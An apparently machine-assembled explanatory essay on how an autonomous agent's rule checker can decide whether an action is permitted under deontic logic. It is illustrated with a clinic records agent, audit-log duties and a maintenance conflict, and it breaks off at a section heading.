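# How autonomous agents should check whether an action is permitted under evolving norms

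## What does it mean to check that an action is permitted?

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that chooses and carries out its own actions without a person approving each one. Many such agents work under norms, which are rules that oblige, forbid or permit something, often only under a stated condition. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes an agent's norms from its mission. For example, a robot's mission may be to drive from one city to another, while its norms limit how it gets there. An agent that follows norms must determine whether they permit an action before taking it. The rule checker is the part of the system that does this.

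The simplest rule checker looks up the rules that match an agent's proposed action and returns a verdict. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents built on language models, has a checker that can allow an action, deny it, or ask for confirmation. This is enough for many actions, but others create new duties. For these, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* that a checker must also work out what follows from permitting the action. In one of their cases, a compliance officer reads a regulated dataset, which creates a duty to log the access within 60 seconds.

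The following example is invented, though close to theirs. A clinic runs a records agent under three rules:

- The agent may open a patient's file.
- When the agent opens a file, it must write an entry in the audit log within 60 seconds.
- The agent must not write to the audit log while the log is under maintenance.

Suppose maintenance runs from 9:58 to 10:05, and a doctor asks for a file at 10:00. Looking up "open file" correctly returns "permitted", since the first rule allows it and no rule forbids it. So the agent opens the file. It must then write the entry by 10:01, but it may not write anything until 10:05, so it will break a rule whether or not it writes the entry on time.

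### Obligation, prohibition and permission

The logic of these notions is deontic logic. In its modern form it goes back to the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright and a paper that first appeared in 1951. Von Wright (1956), in *Deontic Logic*, took permission as the one undefined idea and built the others from it. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if leaving it undone is forbidden. Later authors mostly start from obligation instead. Writing $O p$ for "it is obligatory that $p$", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the usual definitions:

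- $p$ is permitted when there is no obligation that not-$p$: $P p = \neg O \neg p$.
- $p$ is forbidden when there is an obligation that not-$p$: $F p = O \neg p$.

These definitions describe weak permission, which is the absence of a prohibition, so the records agent may open the file exactly when it has no obligation to leave it shut. Some systems require strong permission, which needs a norm that allows the act.

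Standard deontic logic adds two axioms to ordinary propositional logic, along with a rule that makes every logical truth obligatory. Under the first axiom, $O(p \to q) \to (O p \to O q)$, if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. The second, $O p \to \neg O \neg p$, prevents $p$ and not-$p$ from both being obligatory. The usual interpretation assigns each situation a set of acceptable worlds, in which everyone meets every obligation. Something is obligatory if it holds in all of those worlds, permitted if it holds in at least one, and forbidden if it holds in none. The second axiom follows from the system's assumption that at least one acceptable world always exists, because $p$ and not-$p$ cannot both hold in the same world.

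Von Wright defended the axiom by appealing to ordinary language. He thought people seem unwilling to call the same act both obligatory and forbidden. The axiom is a strong assumption to make about a rule book, especially one with several authors, though he may be right about how people talk. Between 10:00 and 10:01, the clinic's rules make the log entry both obligatory and forbidden. Standard deontic logic cannot consistently describe that minute, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a checker using this logic could derive any obligation.

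How the audit rule is formalized also matters. Von Wright said that one act commits us to another if the implication between them is obligatory, as promising commits us to keeping the promise. Written this way, the audit rule is $O(\text{open} \to \text{log})$, which forbids opening the file without logging it. During maintenance, logging is also forbidden, or $O \neg \text{log}$. The first axiom then yields $O \neg \text{open}$, so opening the file is forbidden, which contradicts the first rule.

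The alternative is to write $\text{open} \to O\,\text{log}$, a duty that exists only once the file is open. This version does not imply a prohibition on opening. Given the no-conflict axiom, it implies only that the agent does not open the file, which is useless to an agent deciding whether to open it. The two formulas therefore differ on whether opening the file is prohibited. Neither formula represents time, so neither distinguishes ten seconds of maintenance from five minutes.

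### The life of a duty

Time matters when norms are conditional. In *The Analysis of Norms*, from the Gifford Lectures, von Wright divides a norm into parts that include its character (ought, may or must not), its content (the thing to do or leave undone) and its condition of application. Some norms have no condition beyond the opportunity to act. For example, an order to shut a window applies whenever the window is open. Others add a condition, as in an order to shut the window if it starts raining.

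The clinic's audit rule is like the rain example, except that the agent itself causes the condition. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, by Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), describes a planner in which every norm works this way. Carrying out one action obliges the agent to perform another, or prohibits it from doing so, within a set time after the first action finishes. If the clinic counted time that way and a file took 20 seconds to open, the entry would be due 80 seconds after the agent began opening the file.

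The audit rule creates no duty to make an entry until the agent opens a file. Opening the file triggers the duty, which stays pending until the agent meets it or misses the deadline. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, give exact definitions for rules of the form "when this event occurs, then that response within $t$". If the trigger occurs at time $\delta$, the agent fulfils the duty by producing the response between $\delta$ and $\delta + t$, and violates it if $\delta + t$ arrives without the response. Under one of their rules, a care robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the patient is underdressed. The condition is checked when the patient makes the request, so a patient who is underdressed at that moment creates no duty.

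An agent has not violated a duty that is still pending. Von Wright's example is a stranger who must report to the police within a week of arriving in a country, and who may do so at any time that week. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, a prohibition over a period is violated as soon as the agent commits a single forbidden act, but the agent has complied only once the whole period has passed without one.

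*Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) draws two further distinctions that a rule's author can easily overlook. Some duties can be met before they come into force. If the clinic accepts entries written in advance, an agent could log the access at 9:57 and would have already met its duty when it opened the file at 10:00. Some duties also stay in force after a violation. If the logging duty is one of these, an agent that violates it still owes a late entry at 10:05.

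Permissions don't move through a series of states as duties do. In the access-control model of *A Graphical Framework for the Category-Based Metamodel for Access Control and Obligations* (2021), a permission is either issued or not, whereas a duty can be invalid, pending, fulfilled or violated. This is a large part of why lookups work better for checking permissions than for checking duties.

Unlike most constraints in software, norms can be broken. Shea-Blymyer gives the example of a self-driving car that ought to stop at a stop sign but has no working brakes. If "ought to stop" meant that the car stops in every possible world, this failure could not happen. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) makes the same point about formal specifications, that breaking an obligation does not make the description of the system inconsistent. A checker therefore has to represent cases in which the agent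 breaks a norm, especially because some duties, such as a duty to apologise, arise only then. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations.

### States, actions and transitions

To track a duty over time, researchers usually model the agent's world as a transition system, which consists of states and the possible moves between them. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018) add a starting state and a record of which facts hold in each state. A path through the system is one way events could unfold, and each path either violates a given norm or does not.

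*A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties* (Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues, 2023) labels each transition with the type of action performed and lets the same action lead from one state to several different states. When the records agent tries to open a file, it may succeed, or the server may time out. Only success triggers the duty, but the checker has to give its verdict before anyone knows the outcome.

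A state has to hold more than the facts about files and logs. Two moments can look identical in the clinic's database and still differ in whether the agent owes an entry. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) handles this with a function that lists, for every task in a run of a business process, the obligations in force at that point. For the clinic, such a record would run as follows if the agent opens the file and then waits:

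| Time | Event | Writing to the log | Duty to write an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:58 | Maintenance begins | Forbidden | None |
| 10:00 | Agent opens the file | Forbidden | Pending, due by 10:01 |
| 10:01 | Deadline passes | Forbidden | Violated |
| 10:05 | Maintenance ends | Not forbidden | Violated, perhaps still owed |

On another path, the agent writes the entry at 10:00:30, which meets the duty but breaks the ban on writing. Once the file is open, these are the only two paths, and neither is lawful.

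The audit rule causes no problem on an ordinary day. The clinic faces what Feng and colleagues call a situational conflict, which arises only in particular circumstances. A checker that consults the rules but ignores the maintenance schedule will miss it. By contrast, they call a rule vacuously conflicting if triggering it leads to a violation in every situation, and an engineer could find and repair such a rule before the agent runs.

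### Two senses in which norms evolve

The wording of the clinic's three rules stays the same between 9:58 and 10:05, but what they require of the agent changes. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) models this by pairing the state of the environment with a separate normative state. One function gives the actions disallowed for each pair, and another updates the normative state as the environment changes. A rule set that always disallows the same actions in the same environment state, whatever happened earlier, needs only one normative state. Similarly, *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for AI agents, checks each proposed tool call and updates its own state after an allowed call finishes, so the same call can get a different result a moment later.

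Norms also evolve when someone adds, repeals or amends a rule, which is norm change in the proper sense. For example, the clinic might cut its 60 seconds to 30 while an entry is pending. Dell'Anna and colleagues define a revision as replacing one set of norms with another, and call it a relaxation if fewer paths count as violations afterwards, as when a road's speed limit rises from 15 to 20 km/h.

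The difference affects what an agent can foresee. An agent that knows the rules and the maintenance schedule can work out at 10:00 that opening the file will leave it with a duty it cannot fulfil, but not that the clinic's managers will shorten the deadline at 10:00:20.

### Three questions for a checker

Norms can apply to actions, such as the rule that teachers must not disclose a student's personal file to a third party, or to states, such as the rule that there must be no food in the laboratories, whoever brought it in. Kulicki and colleagues give these university examples, and their model accordingly marks each transition and, separately, each state as acceptable or not.

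A checker can test whether the action is allowed now. At 10:00 the clinic's first rule permits opening the file. The checker can also test whether the resulting state is acceptable. Just after 10:00 the file is open and an entry is due within a minute. Nothing is overdue, so no rule has yet been broken and the state looks acceptable.

Each test evaluates only a single step. Kulicki and colleagues note that marking whole paths would be more precise, but they don't pursue this. A checker that evaluated whole paths would determine whether the agent can still lawfully do everything that the action will require of it. For the records agent, this depends on when the maintenance is due to end and whether the people running it finish on time, neither of which appears in the entry for "open file".

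## Does permission need an explicit grant, or only the absence of a prohibition?

Suppose the doctor also asks the records agent to print the file. The clinic's three rules cover only opening files and writing to the audit log, so they neither permit nor forbid printing.

Von Wright distinguished these two ideas as weak and strong permission in his 1963 book *Norm and Action*. *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms* (Hansen and van der Torre, 2008) quotes his definition of strong permission, which requires that an act is not forbidden and is subject to a norm. So the agent has only weak permission to print, but strong permission to open the file. Von Wright counted only strong permission as a kind of norm. His definition assumes that nobody forbids what a norm grants. Actual rule books can permit and forbid the same act, so some later definitions of strong permission require only the grant.

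If one authority issues all the rules, weak permission may be enough. In 1979, the philosopher David Lewis described a game with one such authority, a master who commands a slave. The master's prohibitions divide the slave's possible actions into forbidden and permitted ones, and Hansen and van der Torre note that strong permission is unnecessary in this game.

In a 1986 example from the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin, a king, Rex, appoints a Minister whose commands bind the subjects as Rex's own do, except that the Minister cannot alter what Rex has commanded or permitted. Rex permits hunting on Saturdays, and the Minister then bans hunting all week. The ban has no effect on Saturdays. If Rex had never mentioned hunting, the ban would have covered Saturdays too. Nobody had forbidden hunting when Rex permitted it, so the permission made no difference at the time, but it limited what the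 Minister could do later.

Another problem with weak permission is that a prohibition can be missing for more than one reason. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a park where one rule forbids vehicles to enter and another obliges them to enter in an emergency. If neither rule outranks the other, the logic derives neither a duty to stay out nor a duty to enter, so both are weakly permitted. A checker that only looks for prohibitions would treat an ambulance caught in this conflict as if the park had no rules about vehicles.

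### What to do when the norms are silent

A checker still has to return a verdict on printing, so its designer needs a closure rule, a default for cases the norms don't cover. Under "allowed unless forbidden", weak permission is enough and the agent prints the file. Under "forbidden unless allowed", the agent refuses because it lacks strong permission.

The choice matters when whoever wrote the rules forgot something. If a clinic forgot to forbid sending files to outside addresses, an agent that may do anything not forbidden could send them. An agent that needs explicit permission wouldn't, but it would also refuse harmless requests that nobody had thought to list.

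A checker that follows "forbidden unless allowed" should treat whatever is obligatory as permitted. The clinic's second rule obliges the agent to write a log entry, but no rule explicitly permits it, so a checker that searched only for explicit grants would block an action the rules require. The default must also apply only to actions, not to refraining from them. Otherwise the agent would be forbidden both to print and to refrain from printing, since no rule permits either.

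Logic alone doesn't settle the question. Bulygin and Carlos Alchourrón argued in *Normative Systems* (1971) that the principle "whatever is not forbidden is permitted" combines two claims. In the weak sense of "permitted", it means only that whatever is not forbidden is not forbidden. This is true of every rule book, even an empty one, so it can't fill a gap in any of them. In the strong sense, it means that a rule book has a norm allowing every act that none of its norms forbids. The clinic's rules are a counterexample, since no norm forbids printing and none allows it.

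This argument seems right, and it applies equally to "whatever is not permitted is forbidden". A legislator can make either principle true in the strong sense by enacting it, as when criminal law bars punishment for acts that no statute prohibits. But the enacted principle is then one more norm that somebody had to choose, and so is a checker's default.

### Three kinds of permission in input/output logic

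Rule books imply more permissions than they state. If the agent may open a file when a doctor asks, presumably it may also do so when a doctor asks at night. An account of strong permission has to explain which further permissions follow from the explicit ones.

Input/output logic was designed partly for this. Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, start from the view that people can obey or break norms, but that norms are not true or false. They therefore don't write norms as formulas. A norm is a pair $(a, x)$, where $a$ is a condition and $x$ is what ought to be the case under it. The audit rule becomes $(\text{open}, \text{log})$. Facts go in and duties come out, in three steps:

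1. Take the facts $A$ and add everything that follows from them logically, giving $Cn(A)$.
2. Collect the second member of every norm in the set $G$ whose condition is among those facts.
3. Add everything that follows logically from the results.

In symbols, $out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))$. Facts don't automatically come out as duties, so a file that is open is not necessarily one that ought to be open. One of the stronger versions of the procedure feeds duties back in as if they were facts, so that an agent that ought to open a file also ought to log it.

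Now let $G$ hold the obligations and prohibitions, and let $P$ hold the explicit permissions, written as pairs in the same way. Makinson and van der Torre define three ways in which $x$ can be permitted under condition $a$:

- **Negative permission.** The norms in $G$ do not forbid $x$ under $a$, so $(a, \neg x) \notin out(G)$. This is weak permission.
- **Static positive permission.** The pair $(a, x)$ comes out of $G$ together with at most one norm from $P$, treated for the purpose as if it were an obligation.
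- **Dynamic positive permission.** Forbidding $x$ under $a$ would also forbid something that already has static permission. Formally, $(c, \neg z) \in out(G \cup \{(a, \neg x)\})$ for some statically permitted $(c, z)$ whose condition $c$ could be true.

(Their 2003 introduction calls the last two "forward" and "backward" permission.) To see how they differ, suppose the clinic narrows its first rule so that the agent may open a file when a doctor has asked for it. Then $P$ contains $(\text{request}, \text{open})$. If we ignore maintenance for now, $G$ contains only $(\text{open}, \text{log})$.

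| Action and condition | Negative | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file, given a request at night | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open a file, given only that it is night | Yes | No | Yes |
| Print a file, given a request | Yes | No | No |

The explicit permission also covers requests made at night. If the agent knows only that it is night, it can't use that permission, because nobody has asked for a file. Even so, the clinic's managers could not ban opening files at night without contradicting their own rules. The ban would include nights when a doctor has asked for a file, and the rules already permit opening it then. They could ban printing without creating a contradiction.

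According to Makinson and van der Torre, static permission serves the citizen, who wants to know whether an action is permitted now, and the officials who judge the action afterwards. Dynamic permission serves the legislator, who wants to know what a new prohibition would disturb. A checker deciding on an action is in the citizen's position. Relying on dynamic permission would be a mistake, because in the case in the middle row of the table, the agent could then open files at night that no doctor had requested.

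Using only one explicit permission at a time also prevents permissions from being wrongly combined. In a standard example, Alice may drink and Alice may drive, but it doesn't follow that Alice may drink and drive. Similarly, a clinic might let its agent read patients' files and email outside laboratories, without permitting it to email the files to them. Static permission doesn't support that inference, but the checker has to test the combined action, because it would pass both tool calls if it considered each on its own.

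In *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic*, Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre extended weak and strong (static) permission to the wider family of input/output logics developed since, but did not cover dynamic permission. For seven of these logics, they proved that a fixed set of derivation rules yields exactly the strong permissions that the definition allows. They also defined several tests of whether obligations and permissions are coherent with one another. If a system passes, everything obligatory is strongly permitted, and everything strongly permitted is weakly permitted.

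Some of the newer logics have a built-in consistency check, and the clinic's maintenance rule shows why that matters. Suppose $(\text{maintenance}, \neg\text{log})$ is back in $G$ and a doctor asks for a file at 10:00. If the permission to open is treated as an obligation, the older logic that feeds duties back in derives "open" and then "log", which contradicts "do not log". The logic derives everything from that contradiction, so the agent would have static permission to do anything, including deleting the file.

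With the consistency check, the corresponding newer logic still derives permission to open the file and log it, but it doesn't derive everything else. The coherence test then compares that permission with the duties in force. "Open and log" is inconsistent with "do not log", so the rules fail the test at 10:00, before the agent has done anything. This result is better than a lookup's, but it is crude because the pairs, like the formulas of standard deontic logic, contain no times.

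### Grading actions instead of closing the gap

A checker can also report silence as a separate result, as Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo's Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, or AOPL (2008), does. An AOPL policy lists statements that an action is permitted, not permitted, obligatory or not obligatory under some condition. The policy's writer can mark a statement as holding only "normally" and rank such statements against each other. Software translates the policy and the current state into a logic program and computes its answer sets, the sets of conclusions the program supports.

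Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, restates Gelfond and Lobo's grades. For a single action they are:

- **strongly compliant** if the program entails that the action is permitted;
- **weakly compliant** if the program does not entail that it is not permitted;
- **non-compliant** if the program entails that it is not permitted.

Under the original definition, a "weakly compliant" action may be one that the policy does address, though people often take the term to mean that it doesn't. Meyer and Inclezan (2021), in *APIA*, for example, use it for actions whose status the policy leaves unclear. Inclezan later proved that the original definition makes every strongly compliant action weakly compliant as well, and therefore calls an action "underspecified" if the policy settles neither that it is permitted nor that it is not. An action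 can also be weakly compliant because the policy contradicts itself, as in the ambulance problem. If one statement normally permits an action, another normally prohibits it, and the policy's author has ranked neither above the other, then some answer sets contain the permission and others contain the prohibition. The program entails neither, so the action counts as weakly compliant.

For the records agent at 10:00, opening the file is strongly compliant because the first rule permits it. Printing is weakly compliant and, more precisely, underspecified. Writing to the audit log is non-compliant until 10:05.

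Gelfond and Lobo's AOPL grades duties separately from permissions. The agent complies if it does everything the policy obliges it to do in the current state and nothing the policy obliges it to avoid. At 10:00 no log entry is due, so opening the file also complies with the obligations and gets the best grade available. A minute later the entry is due, and the policy entails both that the agent must write it and that it is not permitted to. This clash is possible in AOPL because the language does not treat "not permitted" and "obliged not to" as equivalent. Inclezan's tool reports such a clash to the policy's author at the highest of three levels of urgency. The lowest level is for duties to take an action whose permission is underspecified, which would apply to the log entry on a day without maintenance.

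The good grade at 10:00 is accurate for that moment, but Meyer and Inclezan point out that AOPL does not define compliance with obligations over a whole course of action.

What an agent does with a middling grade is a further choice. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, describe three modes from earlier work by Harders and Inclezan:

- In Safe mode, the agent looks first for the plan with the highest percentage of explicitly permitted actions, and only then for a short one.
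- In Normal mode, it looks for the shortest plan and uses explicit permission to break ties.
- In Risky mode, it ignores the policy and takes the shortest plan.

Safe and Normal agents never choose non-compliant actions. Neither follows "forbidden unless allowed", since both may print the file if the task requires it. A Safe agent would take a longer route to avoid printing, but a Normal agent would not. The Safe agent's approach seems a sensible way to treat actions the policy doesn't mention, though it makes the agent sensitive to careless drafting. Inclezan warns that a planner that prefers explicitly permitted actions may never select an action that the policy's author forgot to mention.

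Even explicit permission does not cancel an obligation. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) gives two AOPL rules for a self-driving car. One normally permits the car to drive through an intersection when the light is green, and the other obliges it to stop when pedestrians are crossing. If the light is green while pedestrians are crossing, driving through is strongly compliant with the permissions but still breaks the policy, because the car has not stopped.

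### Free choice and the unpaid meal

An agent can also take a permission to cover too much. Suppose a waiter tells a customer, "You may have an apple or a pear." The customer will conclude that each is permitted. Philosophers call this free choice permission. Standard deontic logic does not support the inference, because $P(a \lor b)$ means only that the customer has an apple or a pear in some acceptable world, which could be true even if pears were forbidden.

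The obvious repair is to add the missing inference as a principle:

$$P(a \lor b) \to (P a \land P b)$$

The new principle would make every action permitted if any action is. In standard deontic logic, $P a$ implies $P(a \lor b)$ for any $b$, because any world where $a$ is true is also one where $a \lor b$ is true. The principle then lets us infer $P b$ from $P(a \lor b)$, so permission to have an apple would imply permission to commit burglary.

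One might give up the step from $P a$ to $P(a \lor b)$ and keep the principle. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2013) has an example which shows that this is not enough. Suppose a customer may order a vegetarian meal. Ordering the meal is logically equivalent to ordering it and paying, or ordering it and not paying:

$$\text{order} \equiv (\text{order} \land \text{pay}) \lor (\text{order} \land \neg\text{pay})$$

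If a customer may order a meal, and logically equivalent descriptions are interchangeable inside a permission, then the customer may order it and pay or order it and not pay. The free choice principle treats permission to do one thing or another as permission to do either, so it implies that the customer may order the meal and not pay for it. Hansson took this as a sign that the principle may be at fault. He suggested that free choice applies to a set of options that someone has offered, not to the sentence formed by joining them with "or".

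That diagnosis is convincing, because the waiter offered an apple and a pear as alternatives, but nobody offered the customer a choice between paying and not paying. Van De Putte, in *Free choice permission in STIT*, likewise defines free choice with respect to two particular options, and requires that the agent be permitted to bring about each without the other. That definition leaves open whether the customer may take both pieces of fruit. Barker (2010), in *Free choice permission as resource-sensitive reasoning*, treats permission as a limited resource that a logic should not let the customer use twice, so permission to take either piece does not imply permission to take both.

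*Free choice permission is strong permission* (Asher and Bonevac, 2005) keeps the general free choice inference but treats it as defeasible, meaning that it holds unless something defeats it. On that view, the duty to pay could defeat the step to the unpaid meal. A checker would therefore have to search for defeating norms before relying on any such inference, whereas on Hansson's approach the inference doesn't arise unless someone has offered the options.

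The clinic's first rule has the same structure as the permission to order. Opening a file means opening it and either writing a log entry or not writing one. If the permission covered every way of opening a file, it would cover opening one without logging it, and the audit rule would be pointless. It would also cover opening a file while copying it to a private account. An agent that reasoned this way could find an explicit grant for almost any act by describing it as a way of opening a file.

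Dropping detail from a permission can be as harmful as adding it. Olszewski and colleagues discuss a patient who may take two medicines together, but the first is safe only with the second. Permission to take both does not imply permission to take the first alone, though many logics allow that inference. If the clinic had written its rule as a single permission to open a file and log the access, a checker using such a logic could derive a permission to open the file that omits the logging.

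So a checker should apply a permission to the action as its author described it, and every other norm to the particular way the agent carries it out. For an ordinary request with no maintenance under way, the checker should report that the agent may open the file and must then write an entry within 60 seconds. If the agent opens the file and writes nothing, it violates that duty, but it was still permitted to open the file, just as a customer who leaves without paying was still allowed to order.

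## Is an action permitted whenever it leads to an acceptable state?

Rule books often describe bad outcomes more fully than they describe actions. The clinic's three rules don't mention printing, but a fourth rule might forbid leaving a patient's file where visitors can read it. A checker that judges actions by the states they lead to could then reject printing the file in the waiting room.

The philosopher Alan Ross Anderson gave this idea a logical form in 1958. He added one constant to the ordinary logic of necessity and possibility. Anderson read the constant as the occurrence of a sanction. Later authors mostly write it as $V$ and take it to be true in any state that violates the norms. With $\Box$ for "necessarily" and $\Diamond$ for "possibly", the deontic notions become:

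- $p$ is obligatory when its absence necessarily brings a violation: $O p \leftrightarrow \Box(\neg p \to V)$.
- $p$ is forbidden when its presence necessarily brings a violation: $F p \leftrightarrow \Box(p \to V)$.
- $p$ is permitted when it can be true without a violation: $P p \leftrightarrow \Diamond(p \land \neg V)$.

In *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics*, Anglberger notes that Stig Kanger had proposed an equivalent definition in an unpublished 1950 manuscript. He also lists theorems that count against Anderson's version. One is that if an obligation holds, it holds necessarily. That may suit a fixed moral code, but not the clinic, where a duty starts when the agent opens a file and ends when it writes the entry. Anderson's formulas are also about propositions, such as "the file is open", whereas a checker has to assess actions.

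### Meyer's dynamic deontic logic

The computer scientist John-Jules Meyer (not the co-author of *APIA*) moved the idea from propositions to actions in 1988. Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic* (2019), looks back on the system and its critics. It builds on dynamic logic, which describes what programs do. The formula $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds after every way of carrying out the action $\alpha$, and $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi$ means that it holds after at least one way. Meyer's definitions are then:

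- $F\alpha \leftrightarrow [\alpha]V$: an action is forbidden if every way of doing it ends in a violation.
- $P\alpha \leftrightarrow \langle\alpha\rangle\neg V$: an action is permitted if some way of doing it does not.
- $O\alpha \leftrightarrow F(\text{not-}\alpha)$: an action is obligatory if not doing it is forbidden.

Someone still has to specify which actions lead to $V$. Meyer's database example is a rule against overdrawing a bank account. If an account holds $n$, no violation has occurred, and $n + m$ is below zero, then $V$ holds after any update that adds $m$. The clinic's maintenance rule would work the same way. While maintenance is under way, $[\text{log}]V$ is true, so writing to the log is forbidden.

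The logic also covers combinations of actions. Writing $\alpha;\beta$ for doing $\alpha$ and then $\beta$, Meyer's laws for sequences are:

$$F(\alpha;\beta) \leftrightarrow [\alpha]F\beta$$
$$P(\alpha;\beta) \leftrightarrow \langle\alpha\rangle P\beta$$
$$O(\alpha;\beta) \leftrightarrow O\alpha \land [\alpha]O\beta$$

The law for prohibition follows from the definition. Every way of doing $\alpha$ and then $\beta$ ends in a violation exactly when, after every way of doing $\alpha$, every way of doing $\beta$ ends in one. The law for permission follows by the same reasoning with "some" in place of "every".

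The law for obligation depends on what it means not to do a sequence. For Meyer, an agent doesn't do $\alpha$ followed by $\beta$ if it either doesn't do $\alpha$, or does $\alpha$ and then doesn't do $\beta$. A duty to do the whole sequence forbids both. So an agent that must open a file and then log it must open the file and, once the file is open, must log it.

Two actions can also happen at the same time, written $\alpha \& \beta$. If either is forbidden, so is the combination. Permission for the combination therefore implies permission for each part, $P(\alpha\&\beta) \to P\alpha \land P\beta$. This inference goes wrong when a patient may take a medicine only together with another one. Meyer's logic allows it because an action counts as permitted if there is at least one harmless way of doing it, and the patient can take the first medicine harmlessly with the second.

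### One clean outcome is enough

Meyer's definition of permission is a problem when the agent doesn't control the outcome. Suppose the records agent can send a file to a laboratory through a gateway that usually encrypts messages but sometimes fails to, and that sending a file unencrypted is a violation. Some ways of sending the file end without a violation, so sending it counts as permitted under the definition. This would be true even if the gateway failed nine times out of ten.

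Under an older, opposite definition, which the logician Krister Segerberg gave in 1980, an action is permitted if every way of doing it leads to a satisfactory state. Jan Broersen proposed an equivalent definition in 2004. The gateway fails this test. But if every way of doing $\alpha$ is acceptable, then so is doing $\alpha$ together with anything else, which gives $P\alpha \to P(\alpha\&\beta)$. Meyer's counterexample is that permission to fire a gun would include permission to fire it while aiming at the president. Meyer, Frank Dignum and Roel Wieringa responded by attaching a context to each permission, which limits the actions that count as ways of exercising it. A context for firing the gun could exclude aiming at the president.

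The person with the gun chooses where to aim, but the records agent doesn't control whether the gateway fails. So a checker can handle the gun case by checking the specific act the agent proposes, but for the gateway case it needs a rule for how many of the possible outcomes must be acceptable.

*Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) distinguishes two ways an action can lead to an outcome. An action ensures an outcome if the outcome follows whatever anyone else does, and admits it if the outcome might follow. In Shi's example, a city plans a large factory on a river. A small factory upstream can already dump up to 60 grams of a pollutant a day, and the fish die if the two factories together dump more than 100 grams. Dumping 20 grams from the large factory ensures that the fish survive. Dumping 60 only admits their survival, because they survive only if the small factory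 dumps no more than 40.

Now suppose the city permits the large factory to dump any amount that doesn't kill the fish. The limit is 100 grams if the permission covers every amount that *admits* of the fish surviving, but 40 grams if it covers only amounts that *ensure* their survival.

Shi also considers whether an agent can achieve an outcome with some action that is already permitted. Suppose a contract requires the factory to dump at least 30 grams. It can still ensure that the fish survive, by dumping 35 for instance. If the contract requires at least 50 grams, no amount allowed under it ensures their survival, but some amounts admit of it. That makes four kinds of permission in all:

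| | Ensures the outcome | Admits the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Every such action is permitted** | The city permits up to 40 g | The city permits up to 100 g |
| **Some such action is permitted** | Possible if the contract requires at least 30 g | Possible if the contract requires at least 50 g |

(Shi calls the permissions in the top row "strong" and those in the bottom row "weak", but neither word refers here to whether a norm grants the permission explicitly.)

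With one agent and no uncertainty, ensuring and admitting are the same. In other settings, Shi proves that none of the four kinds can be defined in terms of the others, so a policy language that offers only one of them can't express the rest. Checking them is fast, since the time required is proportional to the size of the formula times the size of the model.

If the city's rule is meant to protect the fish, the limit has to be 40 grams. With a limit of 100, the large factory could dump 100 grams and the small one 60, and the fish would die even though the large factory had stayed within its permission. But if an action is permitted only when it guarantees an acceptable state, the 50-gram contract would leave the large factory no acceptable amount to dump, even if the small factory almost never dumped anything. Few real-world actions guarantee anything in this strict sense, so a checker that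 requires a guarantee needs some assumptions about what other agents will do.

Shi's models also differ from Meyer's in that each state comes with a list of permitted actions, and the formulas relate those actions to outcomes. In Meyer's logic, an action's outcomes determine whether it is permitted.

### A terrible step followed by a harmless one

Ron van der Meyden found a different flaw in Meyer's logic. Half of the law for sequences is the formula

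$$\langle\alpha\rangle P\beta \to P(\alpha;\beta).$$

In Anglberger's version of the example, if remaining silent is permitted after some way of shooting the president, then shooting the president and then remaining silent is permitted. The clinic's agent could likewise put a patient's file in a public folder and delete it a minute later. The folder is empty at the end, and if $V$ is false again by then, the whole sequence is permitted.

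Requiring every outcome to be acceptable doesn't help, because Segerberg's definition also depends only on the end of the sequence. Making $V$ permanent isn't enough either. If $V$ stays true once someone has broken a rule, the agent can't erase its violation by deleting the file, but Meyer's definition would then forbid everything the agent does afterwards, because every later action also ends in a state where $V$ is true.

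Van der Meyden's remedy, in *The Dynamic Logic of Permission*, was to judge each step. His models mark single transitions as permitted, or "green", and a sequence is green only if every step in it is. Shooting the president is not a green step, so no sequence containing it is green, whatever follows. He uses this to define two notions of permission, one of which corresponds to a lack of prohibition. The other is free choice permission, under which every way of carrying out the action that ends in a specified result is green, so the agent may choose any of them.

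Canavotto and Giordani's *Enriching Deontic Logic* distinguishes goal norms from process norms. Let $I$ mean that no norm is violated in a state. A goal permission for $\alpha$ and then $\beta$ requires only $\langle\alpha\rangle\langle\beta\rangle I$, so $I$ must hold at the end. A process permission requires $\langle\alpha\rangle(I \land \langle\beta\rangle I)$, so $I$ must hold after each step. If publishing a file violates a norm and deleting it ends the violation, then publishing and deleting the file meets the goal requirement but not the process requirement.

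Compensating for a violation raises the same difficulty. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* discusses obligations whose violation can be compensated, for example by paying a penalty. An agent that violates such an obligation and then compensates ends up in a state that is less than ideal but still legal in some sense. If "permitted" means true in at least one such state, the original violation counts as permitted. The paper conjectures that every logic with this definition of permission has a similar paradox. A checker should not conclude that speeding was permitted just because the driver paid the fine.

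Judging each step solves van der Meyden's problem, but it loses an advantage of the original approach, which could determine whether an action was permitted from the final state alone. Someone now has to specify which steps are green. The logic in *Automated Reasoning over Deontic Action Logics with Finite Vocabularies* (2014) involves a similar trade-off because it interprets permission independently of what actions bring about.

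### When the state is already bad

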